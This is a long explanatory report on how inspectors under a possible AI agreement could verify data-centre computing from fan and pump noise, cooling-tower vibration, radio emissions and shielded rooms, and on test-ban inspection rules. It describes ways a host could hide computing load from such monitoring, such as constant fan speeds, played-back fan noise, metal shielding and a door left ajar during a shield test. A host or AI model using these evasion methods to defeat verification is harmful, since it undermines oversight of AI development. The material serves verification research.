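The attacker looked for periods when its extra load would push the total above the supply's capacity for at least five minutes. Such periods made up 6.7% of the time. The system detected 54% of them, and 48% of the attacks it launched succeeded. Attacking at random for a similar share of the time would have caught only about 7%.

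These results come from a small experiment in which one of the three neighbours was a real rack and the other two were loudspeakers playing recordings of servers. The researchers simulated a full year by shuffling half-hour pieces of a 24-hour recording, so the simulation includes only one day of real conditions. Most of the other servers in the room were idle, which made it quieter than a busy commercial hall. Islam and colleagues put the method's range at ten metres or a little more.

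Karimi and Arab (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, used some of the same recordings to estimate power consumption from a single microphone. They divided the servers' power range into four equal bands and trained a neural network to choose the right band for each 20 seconds of sound. It was correct 97% of the time in the quiet laboratory and 85% in the data centre, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers split each recording of just under six hours into 20-second pieces and assigned them to training or testing at random. Most test pieces were therefore recorded within moments of a training piece. A fairer test would use a recording from another day.

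Unlike these researchers, an inspector could put a microphone at every rack, or ask the host to load one rack at a time and measure the a values directly. However, the host could hide changes in load by running the fans at full speed all the time. This would use a lot of power, because a fan needs about eight times as much power to turn twice as fast. The host could also play recorded fan noise through loudspeakers.

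### Delay and echo

Fans respond to temperature, which lags behind the computing load. After a sudden increase in load, the Dell servers' fans ran much too fast for a while before settling. Two SuperMicro servers raised their fan speed only slightly at first, then further once the higher load had persisted. Islam and colleagues therefore made their attacker wait two minutes after any sharp change in the noise.

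This delay would hide the rhythm of AI training. Suppose each training step lasts 3 seconds and the fans smooth out changes in load with a time constant of a minute. They would reduce the variation by a factor of

2π × 60 / 3 ≈ 126

A 20% swing in power would become a 0.16% swing in fan speed. Under the fifth-power rule, the noise would vary by 0.03 dB, far too little to detect in a busy hall. An inspector could hear that a long job had started or stopped, but not the steps within it. The whine of the voltage regulators responds to power without the fans' delay and might reveal the timing of those steps, though none of these studies tested it with GPUs.

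Reverberation also limits what a microphone can reveal. Sound in a hall with hard surfaces reflects many times before it dies away. At a certain distance from a source, the reflected sound is as strong as the direct sound. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, this distance in metres is roughly

r = 0.057 · √(V / T)

where V is the volume of the room in cubic metres and T is the time in seconds that a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. A hall with a floor of 1,000 square metres, a height of 5 m and a fading time of 1.5 seconds gives a distance of 3.3 m. Farther away than this, the sound is almost equally loud everywhere, so comparing microphones says little about where it came from. The echoes do much less harm to the timing of fan noise, which changes over minutes.

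### A reactor's cooling towers

The closest thing to an inspector's test of cooling noise comes from nuclear research. For *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* (2022), Chengping Chai and colleagues recorded sound and ground vibration about 50 m from the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments, runs at its full power of 85 megawatts for about three weeks at a time and then stops. The recordings came from one station with a geophone, which measures ground movement, and three sensors for infrasound, which is too low for people to hear.

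Software trained on these recordings distinguished a running reactor from a stopped one with 98% accuracy. It was less reliable at recognising the change between the two states and at choosing among five power levels from 10% to 90%, where accuracy fell as low as 66%. Combining sound and vibration gave the best results, and vibration contributed more.

*Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (Seismological Society of America, 2022) reports that the signals came largely from the cooling tower's fans and pumps. Chai told the society that the method could help verify that a reactor is operating as declared. The team also noticed vibrations from a noisy pump while the reactor was off, and these disappeared when staff replaced the pump. Ordinary maintenance can therefore change the signature an inspector relies on.

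In *The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor*, Marcillo, Maceira and colleagues found that a tone at about 21.4 Hz and several harmonics appeared as the reactor reached 90% of full power. An eight-bladed cooling-tower fan turning at about 160 rpm would produce this tone. Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, later monitored four of the reactor's cycles with smartphones 69, 101 and 914 m from the cooling towers. Over 11 months, the tone stayed between 21.14 and 21.40 Hz. When other noise hid the signal, adding the energy of the tone and its harmonics made the reactor's activity much easier to recognise.

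Low frequencies suit this kind of monitoring because air hardly absorbs them. A 21 Hz tone loses about 22 dB to spreading between 69 and 914 m, and almost nothing to absorption. At 35 kHz, air absorbs roughly 1 dB per metre, so the laptop's whine would lose more than 800 dB to absorption over the same distance.

Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023), in *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, also tested the approach at the 105-megawatt Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, with six stations near its cooling tower. This time they gave the software no labelled examples, and it sorted the recordings into two groups. They then compared the groups with the operating logs.

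| Reactor | Data | Running correctly identified | Stopped correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Vertical ground vibration | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Oak Ridge | Sound | 100% | 85% |
| Idaho | Vertical ground vibration, best-studied station | 97% | 99% |
| Idaho | Vertical ground vibration, majority vote of six stations | 95% | 99% |

The software could separate the two states but not identify which was which. At Oak Ridge, the vibrations were stronger when the reactor was running, but at the Idaho station in the third row, vibrations between 5 and 50 Hz were weaker. An inspector who assumed that more vibration meant more activity could have mistaken one state for the other.

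Chai and colleagues averaged the signal over an hour. At Oak Ridge, 15 minutes was also enough, but with 5 minutes the software often gave the wrong result when the reactor was stopped. At one Idaho station, strong local noise made the sound recordings unusable and the vibration results poor.

Chai, Marcillo and Maceira have also worked on identifying individual machines, partly with colleagues at other laboratories. *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* reports that each fan produced distinct frequencies at each speed, and that the vibrations of two fans running together were the sum of their separate vibrations. In *An algorithmic approach to predicting mechanical draft cooling tower fan speeds*, Eaton, Cárdenas and colleagues (2022) measured the speeds of several fans at once from infrasound, at both reactors. They relied on the fixed ratio between a fan's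 blade tone and its motor's tone, which depends on the number of blades and the gearbox. They had to identify the gearbox ratio by hand, but a host could easily supply it.

Such sensors also pick up activities unrelated to cooling. Cárdenas, Garcés and colleagues (2021) could detect a crane moving at a large research reactor and tell whether it was carrying a load (*Persistent Acoustic Sensing For Monitoring A Reactor Facility*). A data centre's owner might object to a sensor that revealed deliveries or construction work. Microphones that cover the audible range could also record conversations, but filtering out everything above 50 Hz would make speech unintelligible while keeping the cooling tower's main tone.

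### From a reactor to a data centre

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one that draws 85 megawatts has about as much heat to remove as the Oak Ridge reactor. Many data centres also use similar cooling towers. Monitoring that can tell whether the reactor is on or off should therefore work on data centres too, and an inspector could use it to check that a hall the owner has declared closed is still closed. Hiding a large computing load from this check would be difficult because its heat must be removed, but faking one with electric heaters would be easier.

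Measuring a partial load would be harder. Even at the reactor, where the researchers had a year of recordings and knew the true power, the software often chose the wrong level. A data centre may also never stop, so the inspector would have no quiet period for comparison. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the cooling load of AI facilities as continuous and high, while the load at conventional data centres rises and falls over the day. The host might have to shut down a hall briefly so that the inspector could record the difference.

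The weather would complicate these measurements, because cooling fans must work harder on a hot day to remove the same amount of heat. In slides from 2021, the US Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D challenges researchers to estimate the Oak Ridge reactor's power in variable weather. An inspector would at least need a record of temperature and humidity. In a cooling tower, falling water also makes noise. *TM S-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a US military manual on machinery noise, notes that this noise usually dominates at higher frequencies and hardly changes when the fans slow down, so the low frequencies are the better guide to load.

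Loudness alone is a poor measure of a facility's size. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* identifies the type of cooling as the most likely reason some facilities are louder than others, and cites an estimate that the loudness of cooling equipment varies by 15 to 30 dB. That is a factor of 30 to 1,000 in sound power, so a small site with noisy coolers could easily be louder than a large site with quiet ones. The estimate applies to individual equipment, and nobody has yet measured whole facilities to the same standard. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also found few systematic measurements. It lists backup generators as another source of noise, but generator tests are intermittent, while the cooling runs continuously.

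### Pumps in place of fans

Many AI servers now use liquid cooling, in which a metal plate on each processor transfers heat to a flowing liquid. A litre of water carries away about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so a 100-kilowatt rack whose coolant warms by 10°C needs about 8.3 cubic metres of air a second but only 2.4 litres of water. Liquid cooling therefore removes most of the need for server fans and most of the sound that Islam and colleagues used. Some servers keep a few fans for their memory and other parts, but the sound of these fans is weaker evidence of what the processors are doing.

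The pumps that circulate the liquid also produce tones. By the same formula as for a fan, a pump whose wheel has six vanes and turns 3,000 times a minute produces pressure pulses at 300 Hz. *Acoustic Measurement Infrastructure* describes a system at the Idaho reactor that identifies the reactor's operating state from pressure pulses in the main coolant pumps. Pumps may be harder to interpret than fans from outside. At Oak Ridge, the cooling-tower pumps produced mostly a broad band of vibration from 5 to 50 Hz, without the fans' clear tones.

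A pump's sound may not depend on the processors' load. If the pump runs at a constant speed, the liquid comes back warmer when the processors work harder. One pump may also serve several racks, in which case the inspector cannot use its sound to follow each rack separately.

The heat still has to leave the building, so chillers, cooling towers or outdoor radiators remain sources of sound. A chiller works like a large refrigerator, and its compressor hums. Liquid cooling can reduce the need for chillers because processors can be cooled with warmer liquid than air-cooled halls can use, so outdoor fans may be enough in cool weather. An inspector who hears the chillers start should therefore check the outdoor temperature before concluding that the computing load has increased.

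If the host allows access to the pipes, the inspector can measure the heat more directly. A clamp-on flow meter sends pulses of ultrasound through a pipe with and against the flow, and calculates the speed of the liquid from the difference in travel time. The inspector also measures the temperature of the supply and return pipes with a thermometer on each, and can then calculate the power in watts using the heat formula given earlier for air, but with the liquid's density and heat capacity. This method doesn't need a library of recordings, and the instruments don't touch the coolant or the computers.

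## Shielded rooms and the standards they are built to

A host can put computers in a metal room to block nearly all the radio signals that an antenna outside would detect. A good shielded room weakens radio waves by about 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power, so an inspector who picks up nothing outside one cannot tell from that alone whether the machines inside are off. A flow meter on a cooling pipe still works because it does not depend on radio signals.

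### How a metal wall stops a field

A radio wave that reaches a metal wall drives currents in the surface, and these currents send most of the wave back. How much comes back depends on impedance, the ratio of the electric to the magnetic field. It is 377 ohms for a radio wave in air but only about 0.012 ohms in copper at 1 GHz. The resulting loss by reflection is

R = 20·log₁₀(377 / (4 × 0.012)) ≈ 78 dB

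The part that enters the metal dies away as it travels. In one skin depth, the field falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 8.7 dB. The skin depth is

δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ the permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. For a wall of thickness t that is thicker than about one skin depth, the total shielding effectiveness in decibels is roughly R + 8.7 · t/δ.

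| Frequency | Typical source | Skin depth in copper | Absorbed by 1 mm of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | Mains current | 8.5 mm | 1 dB |
| 1.5 kHz | Batches of mining calculations | 1.7 mm | 5 dB |
| 70 kHz | Power supply ripple | 0.25 mm | 35 dB |
| 300 kHz | Voltage regulators | 0.12 mm | 72 dB |
| 1 GHz | Clocks and their harmonics | 0.002 mm | Over 4,000 dB |

At radio frequencies, almost any continuous sheet of metal is thick enough to shield effectively. Even kitchen foil absorbs around 50 dB at 1 GHz. *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), says that only metal, such as a fine steel mesh, shields efficiently, and that masonry, glass, concrete and wood are no significant obstacle.

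Low-frequency magnetic fields are harder to stop. A thin wall absorbs little of them and reflects them less well, because the impedance of a magnetic field close to its source is far below the 377 ohms of free space and so closer to the metal's. Steel helps because its high permeability shortens the skin depth. Canada's specification for shielded rooms, the Communications Security Establishment's *Criteria for the Design, Fabrication, Supply, Installation and Acceptance Testing* (1999), describes walls of wooden panels faced with zinc-treated steel. It requires 100 dB of attenuation from 1 MHz to 10 GHz, but only 95 dB at 200 kHz and 55 dB at 10 kHz.

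The shielding's weakness at low frequencies is little help to an inspector. The magnetic sensor for detecting hidden mining worked only within about 28 cm of a computer, even with no shielded room in the way.

### Doors, vents, pipes and cables

The openings in a shielded room usually determine how well it works. A gap in the metal forces the wall's currents to flow around it, and the gap then radiates like an antenna. A common rule of thumb for a narrow slot of length L is

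shielding effectiveness ≈ 20·log₁₀(λ / 2L)

At 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 30 cm, a slot 1.5 cm long limits the shielding to about 20 dB however thick the wall is. At 5 GHz the same slot limits it to 6 dB.

The gap around a door is therefore a serious problem. The Canadian specification calls for one or two rings of springy beryllium-copper fingers that press against the whole frame when the door closes. Dirt and wear spoil the contact, so staff must be able to replace the fingers with ordinary hand tools. For doors opened more than ten times an hour, the specification recommends a lockway with two doors, wired so that only one can open at a time. A powered door has to open and close within 20 seconds, and an alarm sounds if something holds it open.

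Air has to get in and out as well. Builders cover the vents with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, because a tube carries radio waves only above a certain cut-off frequency. For a round tube of diameter d this is

f(cut-off) ≈ 0.59 · c / d

where c is the speed of light. The cut-off of a 5 mm tube is about 35 GHz. Well below this frequency, the field weakens by nearly 32 dB for every diameter it travels along the tube, so a 5 mm tube only has to be about 16 mm long to weaken a 10 GHz signal by 100 dB. Above 35 GHz, it lets signals through.

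Cooling an AI hall through these honeycomb vents would require a large vent area. The Canadian specification rates the vents at an air speed of 7 metres a second, so the air-cooled 100-kilowatt rack described earlier, which needs 8.3 cubic metres of air a second, would require about 1.2 square metres of vent for incoming air and the same area for exhaust. If the air conditioners are inside the room, or the processors are liquid-cooled, only pipes have to cross the wall.

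BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* warns that emanations can jump onto power cables, air ducts and water pipes and travel along them with very little loss. In Canadian shielded rooms, all services enter through a single metal plate. Every pipe is joined to the plate and has an insulating joint outside the room. Because water conducts electricity, fire-sprinkler pipes must stay dry until there is a fire, but cooling pipes are always full. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, an AI research institute in California, notes that even quite pure cooling water can carry an electrical signal and suggests grounding the water to the walls of the enclosure.

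Optical fibre is the simplest way to carry data through the shield. Glass does not conduct, so a fibre can pass through a narrow metal tube of the kind used in vents. A wire in the same tube would ruin the shield, because the tube and the wire together carry signals of any frequency. For the same reason, the Canadian specification warns builders not to put a metal spring inside a plastic air hose to stop it from kinking.

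Electric power needs wires, so each wire runs through a filter of coils and capacitors that passes the mains current and blocks higher frequencies. The Canadian filters must provide at least 100 dB of attenuation from 14 kHz to 10 GHz. Such a filter would reduce a 1 millivolt ripple from a server's power supply, at around 70 kHz, to 10 nanovolts, which is too small for an inspector outside to use to count the power supplies.

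Slower changes in the load still get through the filters. MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters usually pass frequencies up to some kilohertz, since a filter that cut off close to 60 Hz would waste power. A training run with 3-second steps would still make the room's power draw rise and fall every 3 seconds, unless the host smoothed it with batteries or similar equipment. A shielded room also gives off as much heat as any other. It is best at removing the evidence from antennas and power-supply ripple.

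### Levels, zones and secrets

The US specification for these rooms is NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). Its full text became public in 2000, after an appeal against the refusal of a freedom-of-information request. It requires filters that provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, and an enclosure that keeps its performance for at least five years with routine maintenance. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, in In Compliance Magazine, gives the enclosure's required attenuation as up to 100 dB at 10 GHz.

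Not every secure room is this well shielded. SCIFs, the US facilities for handling the most sensitive intelligence, are built to a directive called ICD 705. According to In Compliance Magazine, the radio shielding shown in those rules is a layer of foil between sheets of plasterboard that extends only 15 to 20 cm onto the floor and ceiling. NSA 94-106 requires metal on all six sides, with special doors and filters. A government specialist can require more shielding for a particular SCIF, but even this may fall well short of NSA 94-106, according to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*. An inspector should therefore not assume that a "secure" room blocks 100 dB, or that it blocks very little.

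Other standards limit what the equipment itself may emit. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A, the strictest, is for equipment that an eavesdropper might get very close to, and Levels B and C allow stronger emissions. Test & Measurement Tips lists them alongside the three levels of the US document NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. The European Union's counterpart is IASG 7-03 (Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *TEMPEST standards and guides*).

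Kuhn reports that modifying and testing equipment to meet Level A can cost several times as much as the original product. Governments therefore often match equipment to the place where it will stand, using a system of zones. The table shows Germany's minimum requirements, from BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*. A "Zone 1 device" is one whose emanations are weak enough for use in Zone 1, and so on.

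| Zone | Distance to the edge of the controlled area | Equipment for SECRET | Equipment for CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8–20 m | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| 1 | 20–100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| 2 | 100–1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| 3 | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

These are equivalent distances, so shielding counts as added distance. If a room is 10 m from the fence and its walls weaken signals by 20 dB, it is equivalent to an unshielded spot 100 m away. A well-shielded room can count as Zone 3 in the middle of a city. Kuhn adds that almost any device meeting the civilian interference limits is safe in Zone 3, so a host with a very large site or very good shielding can use ordinary computers.

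To assign the zones, specialists measure how much each room weakens a signal on its way to the best listening spot outside the perimeter. A host that has taken these measurements has the figures an inspector would need, at least for listening from the perimeter.

The emission limits in SDIP-27 and its American and European counterparts are not public, and a manufacturer that wants the classified parts of Germany's test requirements has to prove a legitimate need for them (BSI). In April 2026 the EU partially declassified the Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on TEMPEST Zoning Procedures* (2016), but released only the cover pages. The rest is still secret, although the EU has since replaced the document. A similar release in May 2026 disclosed that EU officials had drafted rules for a new "Facility Zone 3", but not the rules themselves (Council of the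 European Union's *Update of the Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Selection and Installation* (2023)).

An inspector from another country can therefore check a room against published figures, but cannot check a "Level A" label on a server. Measuring the strength of the server's emissions would be enough for the inspector's purposes.

### How long an inspector would have to listen

Suppose an antenna can read a GPU's signal in a 0.12-second recording from 6 m away, the longest distance at which Zhan and colleagues tested their desktop cards. Under the 1/r law, every 20 dB of shielding divides the range by ten, so a 20 dB shield cuts it to 0.6 m.

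An inspector who has to stay 6 m away could try a longer recording. If the signal repeats and the inspector can align the repetitions perfectly, making up for a shield of S decibels takes

T = 0.12 × 10^(S/10) seconds

Without alignment, averaging is less effective and the exponent becomes S/5.

| Shield | Range with the original recording | Time needed at 6 m, perfectly aligned | Time needed at 6 m, not aligned |
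|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.6 m | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 40 dB | 6 cm | 20 minutes | 139 days |
| 60 dB | 6 mm | 33 hours | 3,800 years |
| 100 dB | Less than 0.1 mm | 38 years | 380 billion years |

Even the 33 hours are unrealistic. In that time, a memory signal at 1.7 GHz goes through about 2 × 10¹⁴ cycles, and the inspector would have to keep count of them to within a fraction of a cycle. The quartz crystals that time computers drift by far more than this. The inspector couldn't correct for the drift by following the signal, as is normally done, because the signal is too weak to pick out of the noise. The computer would also have to repeat the same work exactly for all 33 hours.

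If an inspector only wanted to find a rhythm shared by ten thousand processors in a large hall, their combined signal would make up for 40 dB of shielding. Behind a 100 dB shield, it would still be 60 dB too weak.

### Sending a signal in

A listener who gets nothing from a shielded machine might instead transmit a radio signal at it and study the reflection. Engineers call this backscattering. The reflection depends on how well the machine's impedance matches the probe's:

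Γ = (Z(machine) − Z(probe)) / (Z(machine) + Z(probe))

Γ is the reflected fraction of the signal's voltage. A chip's impedance changes slightly as its transistors switch. If the probe has an impedance of 50 ohms and the machine's rises from 60 to 61 ohms, Γ rises from 0.091 to 0.099. The reflection therefore varies slightly with the chip's activity, even if the chip's own emissions are too weak to detect.

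Awal and Rahman (2026), in *ShieldBypass*, tested whether a program running on a shielded circuit board can be identified from outside the shield. They covered a small board with each of three shielding materials and used a probe just outside to send signals between 5 and 6 GHz, frequencies they chose because the shields were not designed to block them. A simple processor on the board's reprogrammable chip was either idle, blinking a light or doing heavy arithmetic. They then used software to try to identify which of the three programs was running. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

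| Shield | Effectiveness above 3 GHz | Correct by listening only | Correct from reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Under 33 dB | 59% | 72% |
| Aluminium with a cobalt alloy | Under 24 dB | 63% | 89% |
| Copper with a cobalt-nickel-iron alloy | Under 20 dB | 70% | 85% |

Reflections gave better results with all three shields, though it is unclear by how much. The percentages given here come from the paper's table of results, but the accuracy is given as about 99% in its text. The conditions were also favourable, because the board sent a trigger signal while each program was running and every recording was an average of 100 measurements. Awal and Rahman saw the same pattern on a microcontroller, another simple device, but did not test a GPU.

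The method is unlikely to work against a proper shielded room, because the signal has to cross the wall twice. A 100 dB wall therefore weakens it by 200 dB. If an inspector transmitted 1 watt, or 30 dBm, at most −170 dBm would come back from inside, only 4 dB above the thermal noise in a 1 Hz band. Distance would weaken it further, and the chip's activity changes only a small part of the reflection. The outside of the wall would also reflect a much stronger signal back at the receiver. NSA 94-106 covers frequencies up to 10 GHz, so a room that meets it has no weak spot between 5 and 6 GHz.

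The experiment is more relevant to lighter shielding, such as a metal cover over a circuit board. Someone who can hold a probe against the cover may learn something about the computation underneath.

### Why an honest host might build one

AI companies have good reason to shield their computers, since a spy could use the same signals as an inspector. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND describes five levels of security for a model's weights. Level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, includes protection against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". For example, the computers must not share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. Level 5, meant to counter the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, includes protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence.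 It also includes adding noise and time delays to counter side-channel attacks.

A newer document turns Level 5 into building requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call for:

- radio shielding around every area where someone could reach the protected models
- power conditioning, so that nobody can analyse the work from the power line
- soundproof walls and, as a rule, no windows
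- racks that meet NSA 94-106 for the computers that run the most sensitive models.

This first draft leaves some questions open, including how much attenuation the rooms need. But the task force behind it includes security engineers from leading AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on features such as shielding because they take years to plan and are hard to add later. If companies follow it, the facilities that matter most to an inspector may also be the best shielded.

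Most data centres are probably not shielded yet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing guidance for AI data centres and invited comments on a draft until 25 September 2026 (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026)).

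A shield is more suspicious the rarer shields are among honest hosts. Suppose half of cheating hosts would build one, but only 5% of honest hosts would. Finding a shield would then multiply the odds that a host is cheating by ten. If security standards led 80% of honest hosts to build shields, and 95% of cheating hosts had them, the odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Some shields are also built for reasons other than secrecy, such as the cages around the CHIME telescope's GPUs, which protect the telescope.

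### Measuring a shield

An inspector can measure how much a shield blocks by putting a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. The standard method, IEEE 299, applies to enclosures at least 2 m across. The inspector first measures the signal with nothing between the two antennas, then measures it again at the same distance with the wall in between. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness at that frequency and place.

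The test in NSA 94-106 follows the same principle. Testers measure magnetic fields at four frequencies from 1 kHz to 1 MHz, with the antennas facing each other at a distance of 61 cm plus the thickness of the wall. They measure radio waves at four frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz, with the transmitter at least 6 m from the wall where there is room, and the receiver can be as close as 5 cm. They check around every door frame, duct and filter, and take at least one measurement for every 180 square feet (17 square metres) of surface. The lowest result counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. A hall 40 m long, 25 m wide and 5 m high would need about 160 measuring points across its walls, floor and ceiling, in addition to those around the openings.

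Owners of shielded rooms are used to outside witnesses. When a Canadian company has to retest its room after five years, it first runs all the tests itself, and a government witness then chooses some of the test points and checks them. An inspector under an AI agreement could work the same way.

A test transmitter can measure shields that a computer's own signals would never get through. At 1 GHz, a signal loses about 48 dB between two simple antennas 6 m apart. A 1-watt test transmitter can send a steady tone, so the receiver can use a bandwidth of only 1 kHz. A server that radiates as much as US law allows, about 0.3 microwatts, may spread that power over 1 MHz. The table shows how far each signal would be above or below the receiver's noise.

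| Measured shield | Test transmitter | Server at the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +120 dB | +24 dB |
| 20 dB | +100 dB | +4 dB |
| 60 dB | +60 dB | −36 dB |
| 100 dB | +20 dB | −76 dB |

With this table, the inspector can judge what to conclude when the receiver detects nothing. If the wall provides no shielding, no server that noisy is running within 6 m. (A server 20 dB quieter would be only just detectable.) Behind a 20 dB shield, the same result is weak evidence that no such server is running. Behind a 60 dB shield it is no evidence, because the receiver would detect nothing whether or not the server was running.

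The test should not disturb the host's work, because a 1-watt transmitter produces a field of about 2.7 volts per metre at 2 m, and computer equipment normally has to tolerate 3 volts per metre.

A host could still cheat by leaving a door slightly open during the test and closing it fully afterwards. The shield would appear weak, and the inspector would later mistake a shielded machine for an idle one. One remedy is to leave a small transmitter running inside, sealed against tampering, and to measure its signal from outside throughout the monitoring. If the signal drops by 40 dB, the shield has changed. MIRI also proposes testing an enclosure with a transmitter inside, but in that case the inspectors' side supplies the shield and wants to confirm that nothing gets out.

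If the shield blocks the computers' signals well, the inspector can ask to put the receiver inside the room, where the shield also reduces interference from mobile networks and broadcasters. Reflections from the metal would make it hard to locate a particular machine, but a fixed antenna could still track changes over time. A sensor on the power line would also have to be on the room's side of the filter. The host may object, because RAND's Level 4 already bans digital devices near the computers that hold a model's weights.

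## Rules for inspectors with instruments, and proposals for AI agreements

An inspector needs the right to bring a receiver into a host's computer hall, and the host needs limits on what the receiver may record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detailed rules on both. Its rules cover radiation detectors and seismometers rather than antennas, but an AI agreement would have to settle the same conflicts.

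The treaty is not in force. According to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for it, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have all ratified, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Most of the treaty's 337 monitoring facilities are already running, but no country can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force. The inspection rules therefore show what governments were willing to sign, but they don't show how well such inspections work.

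### What test-ban inspectors may measure

The rules are in Part II of the treaty's Protocol, which Justice Canada publishes in full. Paragraph 60(e) restricts inspectors to the techniques in paragraph 69. These include photography and infrared imaging, radioactivity measurements, sampling, seismic monitoring, ground-penetrating radar, magnetic field mapping and drilling. Recording the radio emissions of equipment is not on the list, so an inspector could not do it even if the inspection area contained a suspicious computer hall.

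Rules on instruments would be just as important in an AI agreement. The table suggests how some of the Protocol's paragraphs might translate.

| Paragraph | Test-ban rule | Possible rule for a computing facility |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The host may check on arrival that the equipment is approved and certified | The host checks each receiver's model and bandwidth |
| 60(e) | Inspectors use only listed techniques and return irrelevant material | Inspectors use only listed sensors and frequency bands, and erase everything else |
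| 61(e) | The host may examine all measurements and receive copies | The host receives a copy of every recording |
| 89(a) | The host may shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment | The host may switch off screens and cover unrelated machines |
| 89(b) | The host may limit radiation readings to the presence or absence of relevant types and energies | A sensor reports only whether it detects a training rhythm |
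| 92–94 | The host may declare restricted sites, and inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary | Sensors stay outside certain halls |

Paragraphs 86 to 96 contain the Protocol's rules on managed access, which let a host cover or restrict what inspectors see and measure while still showing compliance. An AI agreement would need to define shrouding more carefully, because its effect depends on the material. An antenna can still detect a machine that a cloth hides from a camera, while a metal cover blocks both instruments and hides much of the evidence of what the machine is doing.

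A host must not use access restrictions to conceal a violation (Article IV, paragraph 57(d), of the treaty). If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way (paragraph 60). For example, a host that refused to allow a probe near its processors might offer readings from a shared power cable or a cooling pipe instead. But paragraph 88(c) of the Protocol gives the host the final decision on access, as an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website also emphasises. The inspectors' main protection is that their report must describe how much access they received, so other governments would learn of a refusal.

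Copying the rule on restricted sites would rule out most of the methods in the earlier sections. Each site can cover up to 4 square kilometres, so a computer at the centre of a square site could be up to 1 km from the nearest point where an inspector could put an instrument. At that distance, its radio signal would be 60 dB weaker than at 1 m, by the 1/r law, and the magnetic field of its voltage regulators would be undetectable.

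The timetable is also too slow for inspecting computers. The host learns of a request within six hours, but the inspectors have up to six days to reach the country and another three to start work. They are not allowed to map magnetic fields until the treaty's Executive Council has had a chance to stop the inspection, which can be four weeks after the Council approved the visit. An underground explosion leaves radioactive material and a cavity that last much longer, but a computer's emanations stop when the host switches it off. An inspector who relies on them must either arrive almost without warning or leave sensors in place permanently.

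### A device that keeps a secret from both sides

Some measurements are too revealing for the host to share, even with limits on the frequency band. Nuclear arms control has the same problem, because the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. One solution is the information barrier, mentioned earlier as a way to limit what a GPU sensor reveals. For warheads, the barrier shows the inspector only whether the object passed or failed, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains.

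Both sides have to trust this device, but checking it is difficult. The host has good reason not to let the inspector take the device apart once it has measured a secret object.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the barrier therefore moves the problem from the warhead to the electronics. A modern chip has millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray images to show, so nobody can examine the chip and rule out a hidden function. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are much larger.

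Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital processor. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so the number of neutrons that arrive within a chosen period is evidence of what the object contains.

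The circuit keeps time by charging a capacitor with a steady current:

V = I · t / C

where I is the current, C the capacitance and t the time since the pulse. The voltage V rises in proportion to time. One switch opens the counting period when V reaches a set level, and another closes it at a higher level. Outside that period, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground, so the circuit never counts it. A row of lights shows the total. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead component.

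The raw signal passes through only 15 of the components, so the host can focus its checks on those. Even the totals might reveal something about a warhead, so Kowitt and colleagues also put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. They acknowledge that someone could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to certify the detector, cables and power supply.

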